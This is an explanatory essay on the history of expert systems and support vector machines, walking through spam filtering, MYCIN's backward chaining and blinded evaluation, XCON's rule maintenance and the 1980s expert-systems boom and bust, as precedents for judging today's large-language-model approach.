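# Expert systems and support vector machines: two overtaken approaches to AI and what they imply for the current one

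## The two methods and what replaced them

Expert systems and support vector machines are artificial intelligence methods that each led part of the field for a time before being overtaken. An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, written down as rules, to problems in one domain, such as diagnosing blood infections or configuring computers. Expert systems led applied AI in the 1980s. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier, a program that sorts examples into classes. It draws the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes. SVMs led much of machine learning in the 2000s. The leading approach today is to train large neural networks on vast amounts of data. People who doubt that this approach will ever reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability of one system to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, often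 cite the two older methods as precedents.

A paradigm, or approach, is the set of methods that most researchers in a field build on at a given time. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 account of how sciences change. Dhar (2023) applies it to AI in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, describing how researchers keep a paradigm until the problems it cannot handle pile up, then move to another. An overtaken approach is one that no longer leads, though many people may still use it.

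Deciding whether an e-mail is spam shows how the approaches differ. *Searching Personal Collections* (2024) dates the first known e-mail spam campaign to 1994, so spam filters arrived after the heyday of expert systems. The early filters were still based on the same idea as those systems.

### Spam by hand-written rules

*Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how mail administrators in the mid-1990s fought bulk mail with improvised keyword filters and rules of thumb. Such a filter consists of production rules, which are if-then statements that add a conclusion or take an action when their conditions hold. For example, if the body contains "free money" and the sender is not in the address book, the rule moves the message to the junk folder.

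Microsoft's Outlook 2000 came with 58 patterns of this sort. One of them matched any message whose body contained ",000", "!!" and a dollar sign. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) ran the patterns on 1,099 messages from one person's mail, 481 of them spam. In their original form, the patterns caught 39% of the spam. After the researchers made them ignore capitalization, they caught 53%, and about 95% of the messages they flagged were spam. Missing spam because of its capitalization is a small example of brittleness, the sudden failure of a system on cases just outside those it was built or trained for.

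An expert system works the same way but with far more rules, often hundreds or thousands, and one rule's conclusion can be a condition of another. It therefore needs an inference engine, which decides which rules to apply and in what order. Apache SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, still uses a simple form of this chaining. Its guide for rule writers explains how to define two subrules, each testing for a phrase, and a third rule that holds only when both subrules do.

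Rules are harder to maintain than to write. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) pointed out that hand-built filters require a user skilled enough to write robust rules, and that the user has to keep retuning them because spam keeps changing. Builders of expert systems faced the same problem on a larger scale. They used the term "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" for the difficulty of turning experts' knowledge into rules and keeping it current. According to Dhar, this work could take years or even decades.

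Sahami and colleagues also objected that a rule usually gives only a yes or no. Losing a real email is much worse than seeing an advertisement, so a good filter needs some measure of confidence, which rule sets generally didn't provide.

### Spam by support vector machine

Machine learning automates part of this work. A person collects messages already labeled as spam or legitimate and decides which measurable properties, or features, might matter. An algorithm then calculates from the examples how much weight to give each feature.

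Sahami and colleagues' spam filter, for example, used as features the words in the messages, about 35 phrases such as "be over 21", and about 20 other properties. These included whether the sender's address ended in .edu, whether the message arrived at night, and how much of the subject line consisted of symbols and punctuation. Most of those 20 came out of one short brainstorming meeting. On a test set of 251 messages, the filter caught 94.3% of the spam using words alone. With all the features, it caught 98.3% and flagged no legitimate mail. The test was small, and most of the messages in it were spam, but an hour or so of human thought about features had clearly improved the filter.

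Their classifier was not an SVM. It was naive Bayes, one of the probabilistic methods that spread through AI in the 1990s. It estimates from the labeled messages how often each feature turns up in spam and in legitimate mail, and then multiplies:

P(spam | features) ∝ P(spam) × P(feature 1 | spam) × P(feature 2 | spam) × …

It does the same for legitimate mail and compares the two results. The method is called "naive" because it treats the features as independent of one another within each class, although words in a sentence are not. It still works surprisingly well. On the same set of messages, Outlook's patterns caught 53% of the spam and the naive Bayes filter of Androutsopoulos and colleagues caught 84%. About the same share of the messages flagged by each filter were legitimate. Neither filter was safe enough to delete mail unseen. When the researchers counted one lost legitimate message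 as equal to 999 pieces of spam let through, having no filter scored better than using either one.

An SVM can start from the same list of features. It treats each message as a point in a space with one dimension for every feature. With only two features, such as the number of suspicious phrases and the share of symbols in the subject line, the messages could be plotted on a sheet of paper, with spam mostly toward one corner. Many lines might separate the spam from the rest. The SVM picks the line with the widest gap between it and the nearest points on either side, so that a new message slightly unlike the old ones still tends to fall on the correct side. *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) introduced this method, in which those nearest points alone determine the boundary. They are usually a small part of the training data.

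Sometimes no straight line can separate spam from ordinary mail, for example if spam tends to be either very short or very long and ordinary mail falls in between. An SVM can then draw a curved boundary by using a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two examples. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) describes the underlying idea as mapping the data into a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary can separate classes that needed a curved one before. The designer chooses the features and the kernel, and with it the mapping, before the SVM learns the boundary from the data.

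Researchers soon tried SVMs on spam. *Support vector machines for spam categorization* (1999), a Bell Labs paper, compared them with three other learning methods on two data sets, one restricted to the 1,000 best features and the other with more than 7,000. SVMs and boosted decision trees, which combine many small flowcharts of questions, both reached acceptable accuracy and speed, but the SVMs took much less time to train.

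### Spam by neural network

A spam filter that depends on a list of features misses whatever the list leaves out. If a spammer writes "fr3e", or swaps a Latin letter for a lookalike from another alphabet, a feature that records the word "free" no longer detects it. Someone has to notice the trick and add a feature for it, which brings back some of the upkeep that learning from data was supposed to remove.

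A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes a result to the next layer. Training on data adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the final output. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, which learn their own features. In Dhar's example of images, layers near the input come to respond to lines, curves and colors, and later layers combine these into windows, doors and street signs. In a spam filter, the input can be the characters of the message, and nobody has to decide beforehand that dollar signs matter.

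Gmail's filter works roughly this way. Google (2023) described a new component of its text classifiers that turns the characters of a message into numbers for the network. It handles every language without preprocessing, and Google designed it to withstand spammers' manipulations. Using it in Gmail raised the spam detection rate by 38% and cut false positives by 19.4%. These changes are relative to Gmail's previous way of converting text, so they do not measure how far a neural network outperforms an SVM.

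Under this approach, people still gather and label the messages, design the layers and decide which errors are worst. But training now determines the features, a choice that took Sahami and colleagues a meeting and would take a specialist in medical images much longer.

A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network trained first to predict text and then, usually, on tasks and feedback. A user can ask one whether a message looks like spam without giving it any labeled examples. A company can also train one specifically to detect spam. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reported that a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam blocked 20% more spam in Gmail than before. Much of the progress in LLMs has come from scaling, which means improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, mainly connection strengths).

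### A short timeline

The periods below overlap and their edges are rough.

| Period | Leading approach | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s to about 1990 | Expert systems | Attendance at AI conferences peaks in 1986 |
| 1990s | Probabilistic and statistical methods | Judea Pearl's book on probabilistic reasoning (1988); a new standard textbook gives probability a central place (1995) |
| 1992 to about 2012 | Support vector machines | Papers from Bell Labs in 1992 and 1995 |
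| From 2012 | Deep learning | The neural network AlexNet wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest |
| From 2017 | Language models | Researchers introduce the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs |

*Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how AI research turned toward probability after the market for expert systems collapsed around 1990, so SVMs did not directly replace expert systems. Pearl's Bayesian networks offered a principled way to revise beliefs as evidence came in, whereas expert systems had relied on certainties or on confidence scores from arbitrary rules. By about 1992, statistical methods had also displaced hand-written rules in language parsing. Companies, meanwhile, kept automating decisions with rules and called the result "business logic".

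An SVM could not have taken over most of that business work anyway. It sorts examples into classes, whereas an expert system might work out which parts a computer order needed and how they fitted together. Spam filtering is somewhat unusual in that either method could be tried on it.

The table also doesn't show that neural networks are older than SVMs. Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron, which had a 400-pixel camera and 512 adjustable weights, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a network with a single layer of weights could recognize, and by the 1980s AI textbooks had stopped covering neural networks, according to *Communications of the ACM*. Interest revived after 1986, when a paper in *Nature* demonstrated back-propagation, a method of adjusting the weights in networks with several layers.

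SVMs were developed during that revival. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls that when the method took shape at Bell Labs in 1991, everybody there was working on multilayer neural networks. Vladimir Vapnik's algorithm for finding the widest gap dated from the 1960s. Text prediction is also old, since IBM's speech recognition group was predicting words from the words before them in the 1970s. Much of computer science had written off neural networks before they displaced SVMs around 2012, so any argument from this history has to allow for approaches that lose favor and come back.

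Overtaken methods also persist. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Mobile Money Scan Messages in Ghana* (2026) compares an SVM with naive Bayes and another older classifier for detecting fraudulent text messages. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compares naive Bayes with language models on several classification tasks. After training on 10,000 labeled news stories, naive Bayes assigned new ones to the right topic 89.1% of the time. A language model with 27 billion parameters was right 89.0% of the time without training examples, but it took about 13 seconds per story, compared with a few hundredths of a millisecond for naive Bayes. The language model was much more accurate at judging whether Amazon reviews were favorable (97.8% to 88.2%), although those reviews are public and may have been in its training data.

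Nobody had built that language model to sort news stories or reviews, and this breadth is the main reason people take it seriously as a route to general intelligence. Dhar even names the newest paradigm "General Intelligence", though sceptics dispute whether it deserves the name. Losing the lead is different from falling short of that goal, because an approach could reach general intelligence and then give way to a better one, or lead for decades without reaching it. If newer methods overtook two leading approaches, how much evidence is that about whether the present one will reach general intelligence?

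## MYCIN and XCON: programs built from experts' rules

MYCIN and XCON are among the best-known expert systems, and both are unusually well documented. A group at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using XCON in 1980 to determine how to fit the parts of a customer's order together into a working computer. Each program did a narrow job about as well as the people who normally did it. MYCIN nevertheless never entered routine use, while XCON did and Digital had to keep its rules up to date.

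### Backward chaining in MYCIN

Physicians who suspect meningitis often have to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the organism. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) explain in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* that age, injuries and a weakened immune system make some organisms more likely than others, that different drugs kill different organisms, and that the patient may be allergic to the best drug. Any of this information might be missing or uncertain.

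Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford wrote the knowledge for these decisions as several hundred production rules. MYCIN's inference engine applied them by backward chaining, which means starting from a question and working back to the facts that could settle it. Three simplified rules show the procedure. The number after each rule is its strength, explained below.

- Stain rule: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to live without oxygen), then it is *Bacteroides* (0.6).
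- Gut rule: if the organism came from a normally sterile part of the body, such as the blood, and probably entered through the gut, then it is *Bacteroides* (0.7).
- Oxygen rule: if the organism grew in the culture bottle without air but not in the one with air, then it is anaerobic (0.8).

To identify the organism, the engine collects the rules that have conclusions about its identity, here the stain rule and the gut rule. It tries the stain rule first. No rule has a conclusion about the stain, so the program displays a question, and the physician types that the organism is gram-negative and then that it is rod-shaped. The remaining condition is whether the organism is anaerobic. The oxygen rule has a conclusion about that, so the engine pauses the stain rule and tries the oxygen rule. The physician reports growth only in the bottle without air, which lets the engine finish the stain rule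 and go on to the gut rule.

If the physician had answered "gram-positive" at the start, the engine would have dropped the stain rule at once, and the question about the bottles would not have appeared. Backward chaining limits the questions to those that could affect a conclusion still under consideration.

It also makes the reasoning easy to inspect. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) reported that MYCIN could explain its recommendations and answer questions about how it had reached them. A physician could ask why the bottles mattered, and the program would display the rule it was working on.

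### Certainty factors

Few medical rules hold without exception, so each MYCIN rule carried a certainty factor (CF), a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion, from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Experts chose these numbers by judgment rather than calculating them from patient records.

In the example, the oxygen rule gives a certainty of 0.8 that the organism is anaerobic. The engine treats a set of conditions as only as certain as the weakest of them, so it multiplies the stain rule's 0.6 by 0.8 and gets 0.48. The physician is sure of the facts in the gut rule, which therefore contributes its full 0.7. When two rules support the same conclusion, the engine combines them like this:

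CF = CF₁ + CF₂ × (1 − CF₁)

0.48 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.844

Each supporting rule closes part of the remaining distance to 1, so the total keeps rising but never passes 1. The order of the rules makes no difference. Evidence against a conclusion has a negative factor. In a later version of the scheme, the engine adds the positive and negative factors and divides by 1 minus the smaller of their absolute values. A rule with a factor of −0.4 would lower the total in the example from 0.844 to (0.844 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.74.

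This arithmetic was simple, and an expert could add a rule without revising the numbers on the old ones. But it assumed that the rules drew on separate evidence. Suppose someone adds a rule that also relies on the growth in the bottles and supports *Bacteroides* with a factor of 0.5. The certainty rises from 0.84 to 0.92, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient. The rules' writers had to catch such overlaps themselves. Bayesian networks, which came later, handle this by recording which facts depend on which.

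### The blinded evaluation

An early trial of MYCIN on blood infections went well but was hard to interpret, because the judges were not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Yu and colleagues then designed a stricter test of MYCIN on meningitis.

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules for meningitis picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. At most three could be viral, and the set also had to include tuberculous, fungal and bacterial cases. MYCIN and eight people then chose drugs based on the same written summaries. The people were five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student. They could use any reference book and take as long as they liked. With the treatment each patient had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case,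 or 100 in all.

Eight specialists from other institutions who had published on the treatment of meningitis judged the prescriptions. They read the prescriptions in random order and in a uniform format, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They rated each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

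| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most judges approved (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 4.4 on average | 2 among all five |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

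MYCIN led the best-rated faculty member by two ratings out of 80, too small a margin to show that the program was better. But the result is good evidence that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists, who were strong competition because three of the five faculty members had the credentials to serve as judges themselves.

The judges often disagreed with one another, which helps explain why even the best prescriber scored only 65%. In one case MYCIN recommended penicillin alone. Four judges would have done the same, but the other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

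The hospital's own physicians never missed a treatable organism either, but they did this by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and one drug or none would have been enough in six of those. MYCIN was more selective. It also did well on a case of tuberculous meningitis, which five of the nine human prescriptions failed to cover. Yu and colleagues attributed the program's performance partly to thoroughness, because a rare disease stays in the rules once someone has added it. In the meningitis case, one subtle sign of tuberculosis was a week of headaches before admission.

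Ten cases is a small sample, although Yu and colleagues reported that tests on several hundred others had confirmed MYCIN's competence. The written summaries matter more for interpreting the result, because someone had already examined each patient and decided what to record. The study measured how well MYCIN chose drugs after that work was done.

### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

MYCIN's accuracy was not the main obstacle to its use. Yu and colleagues ended by asking whether practicing physicians would accept the program, whether it would improve patient care, what it would cost and what its legal implications were.

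MYCIN would have been difficult to use on a ward. It ran on a large, shared research computer with no link to hospital records, so a physician would have had to sit at a terminal and type in the history, examination findings and laboratory results one answer at a time. That is a lot of work for advice on a single decision, especially in a disease where hours matter. Most patients there also had no condition that MYCIN covered.

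Someone would also have had to keep the rules up to date, because medical advice changes. For example, physicians came to prefer one penicillin-type drug over another after reports of kidney damage. Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's success partly to frequent updates. For one of the ten cases, the recommended drug combination had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. Stanford had infectious disease specialists working on the program, but an ordinary hospital would have had to find its own or depend on Stanford's.

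MYCIN was also brittle. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, class it with programs that focus on a single task and whose rules often do not specify the limits of their knowledge. For instance, bleeding around the brain can cause a severe headache and a stiff neck, as meningitis does. MYCIN's rules dealt with infections, so if a physician entered such a case, it could go on comparing organisms as possible causes. A human specialist in infections knows some general medicine and can tell when a patient needs a different kind of doctor.

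### Forward chaining in XCON

John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a program he called R1, which Digital came to call XCON, for "expert configurer". Digital let customers choose from so many options that most of the systems it sold were one of a kind, and each needed its own assembly plan. As McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981), Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this planning with conventional programs.

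The first machine XCON configured was the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer with about 420 available components. McDermott (1980) estimated in the technical report *R1* that a person configuring one had to know roughly eight properties of each component, or more than 3,300 facts. The person also had to know the rules for combining components, such as those on power, cabinet space and the order of devices along a shared connection. Much of this knowledge existed only in the experts' heads.

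XCON used forward chaining, which starts from the known facts and applies whatever rules fit them until there is nothing left to do. In each cycle, the engine matches the rules against the facts in its working memory, selects one that fits, and acts on it, which changes the facts for the next cycle.

Suppose an order includes a unibus adaptor, a board that connects the processor to devices such as disk drives and printers, but no power supply for it. XCON has already put the adaptor in the cabinet and has reached the subtask of assigning power supplies. McDermott's report gives four of the rules for this subtask, which in shortened form are:

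- Add supply: if a board in the cabinet has an empty space for its power supply and no supply is available, add one to the order.
- Place supply: if a board in the cabinet has an empty space for its power supply and a supply is available, put the supply in the space.
- Add regulator: if the board is a unibus adaptor and a supply is available but a certain voltage regulator is not, add the regulator to the order.
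- Place both: if the board is a unibus adaptor and both a supply and the regulator are available, put both in the cabinet.

Another rule ends the subtask. Its only condition is that the subtask is the current one, so it always matches.

| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule selected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add supply; end subtask | Add supply | The order now includes a power supply |
| 2 | Place supply; add regulator; end subtask | Add regulator | The order now includes the regulator |
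| 3 | Place supply; place both; end subtask | Place both | The supply and the regulator are in the cabinet |
| 4 | End subtask | End subtask | XCON moves on |

The selection step matters most in cycle 2. If the engine had selected "place supply" there, the supply would have gone into the cabinet without its regulator. The engine avoids this by selecting the more specific of two matching rules, on the assumption that someone wrote it for exactly this situation. This is also why "end subtask" runs last.

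Backward chaining would have been a poor fit for this job, because it works well when the list of possible answers is manageable and the engine has to find out which facts matter. An order supplies its facts at the start, and there are far too many possible layouts to test one by one. XCON built a single layout and almost never had to undo a step, because McDermott had arranged the subtasks so that each decision affected only later ones. The main exception was packing circuit boards into boxes, where it sometimes tried several arrangements. People configuring the same machines, especially novices, often had to undo steps.

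McDermott (1980) reported in a shorter conference paper, also titled *R1*, that a typical order had about 90 components. XCON fired an average of 1,056 rules for each test order and needed two and a half minutes of computer time.

### XCON's record

McDermott and a colleague first visited Digital in December 1978. The manager responsible for configuration was not convinced enough to pay for the work, so they offered to build a prototype. Four months later, the prototype could configure simple orders correctly with about 250 rules. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 it had 750 rules, so the special cases had required twice as many rules as the basic task.

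| Date | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 |
| September 1979 | about 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | about 500 |
| December 1980 | about 850 |
| Around 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |
| 1989 | 10,129 |

In the autumn of 1979 Digital tested the program on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the results, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned details finer than human configurers normally worked out. The experts thought XCON would probably do a better job than people, whose attention lapses.

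XCON did less well in regular use. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders it processed, although Digital had expected it to get at least 90% right before long. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups. Two were input errors and false alarms, and the other three were faults in XCON's own rules or component descriptions, which therefore affected roughly a quarter of all orders. McDermott's explanation was that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. This was a milder form of the brittleness seen in MYCIN. The new orders were for the same machine and came from the same sales force, but they combined parts in ways that the rules didn't cover.

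XCON could survive such a period partly because its mistakes did little harm. A former human configurer checked each plan before the technicians used it, and an error that slipped through might mean a missing cable. McDermott also thought the project was lucky in which machine it started with. Digital had a more serious configuration problem with its older PDP-11 line, which had more than ten times as many components. McDermott believed that if the project had started with the PDP-11, Digital would probably never have adopted XCON.

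XCON's performance did improve. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University teaching page.

Accounts of XCON's savings differ. The Middlesex page gives $25 million a year as of 1986. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, a magazine article from about 1987, gives the same amount and adds that XCON was configuring almost every Digital computer system. The savings came from faster assembly, more satisfied customers and fewer parts given away to make up for errors. The figure of $40 million a year is harder to trace. *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*, a much later web article, also dates it to 1986. It may include savings from Digital's related programs, such as one that helped salespeople choose components, but that is a guess. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989) is a retrospective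 by members of Digital's own team on a decade of this work. By that year the company put the savings at tens of millions of dollars annually, which is compatible with either figure.

The $25 million figure is better supported because a magazine printed it while XCON was in use. Even the lower figure is a large return on a program that reached its first formal test after less than one person-year of work. Results like this helped persuade other companies to invest in their own expert systems.

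### Getting the knowledge out of the experts

McDermott's account clearly shows the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The early work was quick, because an engineer at Digital had already divided the task into subtasks and could hand over two manuals. After that, progress depended on experts correcting the program's mistakes. McDermott ran orders through the program and showed the results to experts, who could explain what was wrong with a particular plan much more easily than they could list what they knew. One complaint often led to several new rules, because it reminded the expert of related situations.

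The experts could also be wrong about how much of their knowledge they had described. For two subtasks, they swore that they had told McDermott everything relevant, so he wrote those parts as ordinary fixed procedures. But they had left things out, and the procedures had to be rewritten as rules too.

Sometimes the missing knowledge was about the company rather than the computer. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and one of the main reasons for building XCON was to add the missing parts. In July 1980 a factory manager complained about this feature. When an order was incomplete, the factory assembled what it could and called the customer, who might want the leftover parts as spares. XCON's plans were no use for this because they included the added components. This came as a shock to McDermott, who helped change the program to configure incomplete orders twice, once with the additions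 and once without. The change took about 50 rules.

### Keeping thousands of rules current

Digital set up a group of 12 people to run XCON. One managed the group, five worked on the rules, three on component data, and three on the flow of information between XCON and the rest of the company. The programmers needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that the group needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over maintenance. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital eventually trained people for this work through a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

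XCON's rules changed because the products changed. Soloway and colleagues (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about a dozen rules every working day. They still considered XCON's performance satisfactory, but the system was becoming harder to change.

McDermott had expected the opposite. One of the two main lessons of the 1980 report was that a rule-based system is "quite easy" to refine and extend, because each rule includes the conditions under which it applies. This was true of adding rules. In XCON's first two years, developers added large new capabilities with almost no change to the existing rules.

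Predicting how a new rule would affect the rest was harder. XCON's rules never referred to one another directly, but they all read and changed the same working memory. On average, any of three different rules could fire just after a given rule, and a typical order took about a thousand steps. The preference for specific rules also made rules depend on one another. In the power supply example, "place supply" is a good rule, but it does nothing for unibus adaptors because two more specific rules fire first. The text of "place supply" doesn't show this, so a programmer who edits it may be surprised to see no effect on those orders. If a programmer deletes "add regulator" as redundant, supplies will be placed without regulators.

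Exceptions also piled up inside the rules. Teaching notes from the University of Auckland reproduce a later XCON rule that helps decide whether a disk can go into a cabinet. One condition is that the computer is not any of five named VAX models. Whenever Digital released a new model, someone had to decide whether it belonged on that list, and on any similar list in thousands of other rules.

Rewriting XCON helped for a while. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues spent about four person-months rebuilding it in a newer version of the rule language, and cut it from 750 rules to 500 while adding capabilities. They eliminated about 150 rules by removing duplicates, replacing groups of narrow rules with general ones and simplifying the program's strategies. McDermott concluded that knowledge added piece by piece tends to become convoluted, and expected that XCON would need more than one such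 rewrite. Six months after the rewrite, it had grown to 850 rules. By 1987 Digital was writing a successor in RIME, a new rule language it had developed to make maintenance easier.

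## The expert systems industry, 1980 to the early 1990s

While Digital was learning what XCON cost to maintain, other companies were hurrying to get their own expert systems. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, reproduces a 1985 projection that put sales of expert systems at $4 million in 1981 and $74 million in 1985. The main international AI conference in 1985 drew more than 7,500 people. Gaines compares it to a rock concert, with thousands trying to get into rooms that seated 500 at most.

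### Why companies bought in

XCON's savings were the standard example, but other organizations also benefited from expert systems. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a history of the industry's start-ups, describes a program that helped American Express decide whether to approve credit-card purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build. Productivity gains alone gave American Express an annual return of 45% to 67% on its investment. NASA used a system to monitor navigation data during the space shuttle's return to Earth. According to The Computer Museum, which exhibited the system in the mid-1980s, it allowed one operator to do work that had taken three.

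Large companies also invested in the suppliers. General Motors and Procter & Gamble bought shares in Teknowledge, a Stanford start-up. The chemical company DuPont joined two insurers and an electric utility in funding a rule-writing tool called KBMS. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at about $1 billion in 1985 alone.

Forecasters expected the growth to continue. The projection in Gaines covers the whole AI market, in millions of dollars:

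| | 1985 | 1990 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers designed for AI | 364 | 1,570 |
| Expert systems | 74 | 810 |
| Language, vision and speech products, and programming languages | 281 | 1,865 |
| Total, without government contracts | 719 | 4,245 |

Other forecasts were higher. Phillips found 1986 predictions of $2 billion to $12 billion for 1990, when actual revenue was about $400 million. Hardware made up just over half of the 1985 total, which left the industry vulnerable if customers stopped needing special computers.

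Butler Cox (1987), a British consultancy, told senior managers which steps to take "now" to gain the full advantage of expert systems. INPUT (1985), a market research firm, was warier. It was certain that people would overrate expert systems and then undervalue them, but did not know how far along that cycle they were.

### Japan, the United States and Britain

In the early 1980s, Japan's government, universities and companies began the Fifth Generation Project, which aimed to achieve AI by 1992. One goal was a computer that people could address in ordinary language.

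Edward Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group had produced MYCIN, presented the project to Americans as a major economic threat. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts his warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested massively in expert systems. He had an interest in the outcome because he had helped found Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two leading suppliers.

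The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 1983. DARPA promised Congress direct military uses, with a self-driving vehicle as a test case. It assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on a large scale once computers improved. Phillips reports that $700 million went to aerospace firms to make them expert in AI.

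Britain's Alvey programme, also from 1983, combined government and industry money for work on knowledge-based systems, chips, software engineering and speech. It revived a field that had been short of funds since a critical government report in 1973. In *Expert systems in UK business*, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins updated their 1984 survey for the programme, but could offer only impressions of what British companies had achieved because most projects had become confidential.

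### The 1984 panel on an "AI winter"

Some researchers were worried well before the money ran out. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a panel discussed whether high expectations would end in disaster. The transcript appeared as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

Drew McDermott of Yale University (not XCON's John McDermott) began with a worst case, though he thought even a milder version unlikely. In it, within five years, Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles didn't drive, the Fifth Generation would make no progress, every start-up would fail and large companies would lose interest. Nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would rename their projects. Some people already called this condition "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

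Roger Schank, also at Yale, expected the trouble to start in big business. Xerox, Exxon, Texas Instruments and others had set up AI groups, but there weren't enough trained people to staff them, and many members had only read a book or two. When these groups disappointed, he thought, company presidents would complain to top Defense Department officials, and research funding would disappear. He also worried that researchers were abandoning the hard scientific problems to build products, and that students would come to think a PhD meant making another expert system.

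B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University blamed a belief that simple designs could do anything if they were big and fast enough, for example if they ran 30,000 rules. He added that analyzing a body of knowledge was difficult, and that AI would get the blame when people without that skill failed. He predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, expected many failures and a shakeout among suppliers, but thought government funding would hold up and probably grow.

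John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would abandon the technology. He thought that those who had hoped for a miracle and got a useful program would simply learn what the technology could do. When an audience member then asked for successful systems other than XCON, he named several but admitted that he did not know how much their owners used them or how much they saved.

Much of the worst case happened when predicted. DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987 and soon moved its computing money to high-performance numerical machines. Japan's project fell short of its goals, which Phillips's sources attribute to inflated expectations, an unfamiliar kind of research facility and unenthusiastic researchers. Ohlander correctly predicted the shakeout but was wrong about the funding. Schank's chain of complaints from company presidents is harder to confirm. Communications of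 the ACM points to disappointing projects, Reagan-era budget cuts and a change of priorities at DARPA. Some of the technical work succeeded, notably in speech recognition, and the vehicle research helped later self-driving projects.

### Teknowledge and IntelliCorp: selling shells without knowledge

MYCIN's inference engine did not depend on facts about infections, so Feigenbaum's group removed the medical rules and called the remainder EMYCIN. A program like this, an inference engine with a language for writing rules, is called an expert system shell. In principle, a bank or factory could buy a shell and add its own experts' knowledge.

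Twenty Stanford researchers founded Teknowledge in 1981 and spent the first year mostly consulting. In 1984 the company released M.1, a shell for personal computers priced at $12,000. Its salespeople demonstrated M.1 with a program that matched wines to meals, which didn't impress corporate buyers. A more powerful shell, S.1, was incompatible with M.1, so customers who outgrew M.1 had to rewrite all their rules. Investors were undeterred, and when Teknowledge went public in March 1986, its shares were priced at 81 times annualized earnings.

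By then Teknowledge was getting about half of its sales from services and only a quarter from software. Cheap competitors such as VP-Expert, which sold for $99, took customers at the low end of the market. In 1988 Teknowledge lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million, and it then merged with a maker of factory computer systems. It returned to profit in 1994 as a much smaller business.

IntelliCorp started in 1980 as IntelliGenetics, which sold software for genetic engineering. That market was small, so the founders turned to shells. Their product, KEE, cost $60,000, five times as much as M.1. The company raised $9 million on the stock market in December 1983, the month KEE was due out, and another $22.7 million two years later. It offered customers apprenticeships in building expert systems, but the skill proved hard to teach. IntelliCorp's own engineers built, or closely helped build, most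 of the successful KEE applications. The company made its last profit in 1989. After a $34 million sale fell through in 1991, IntelliCorp moved into other business software.

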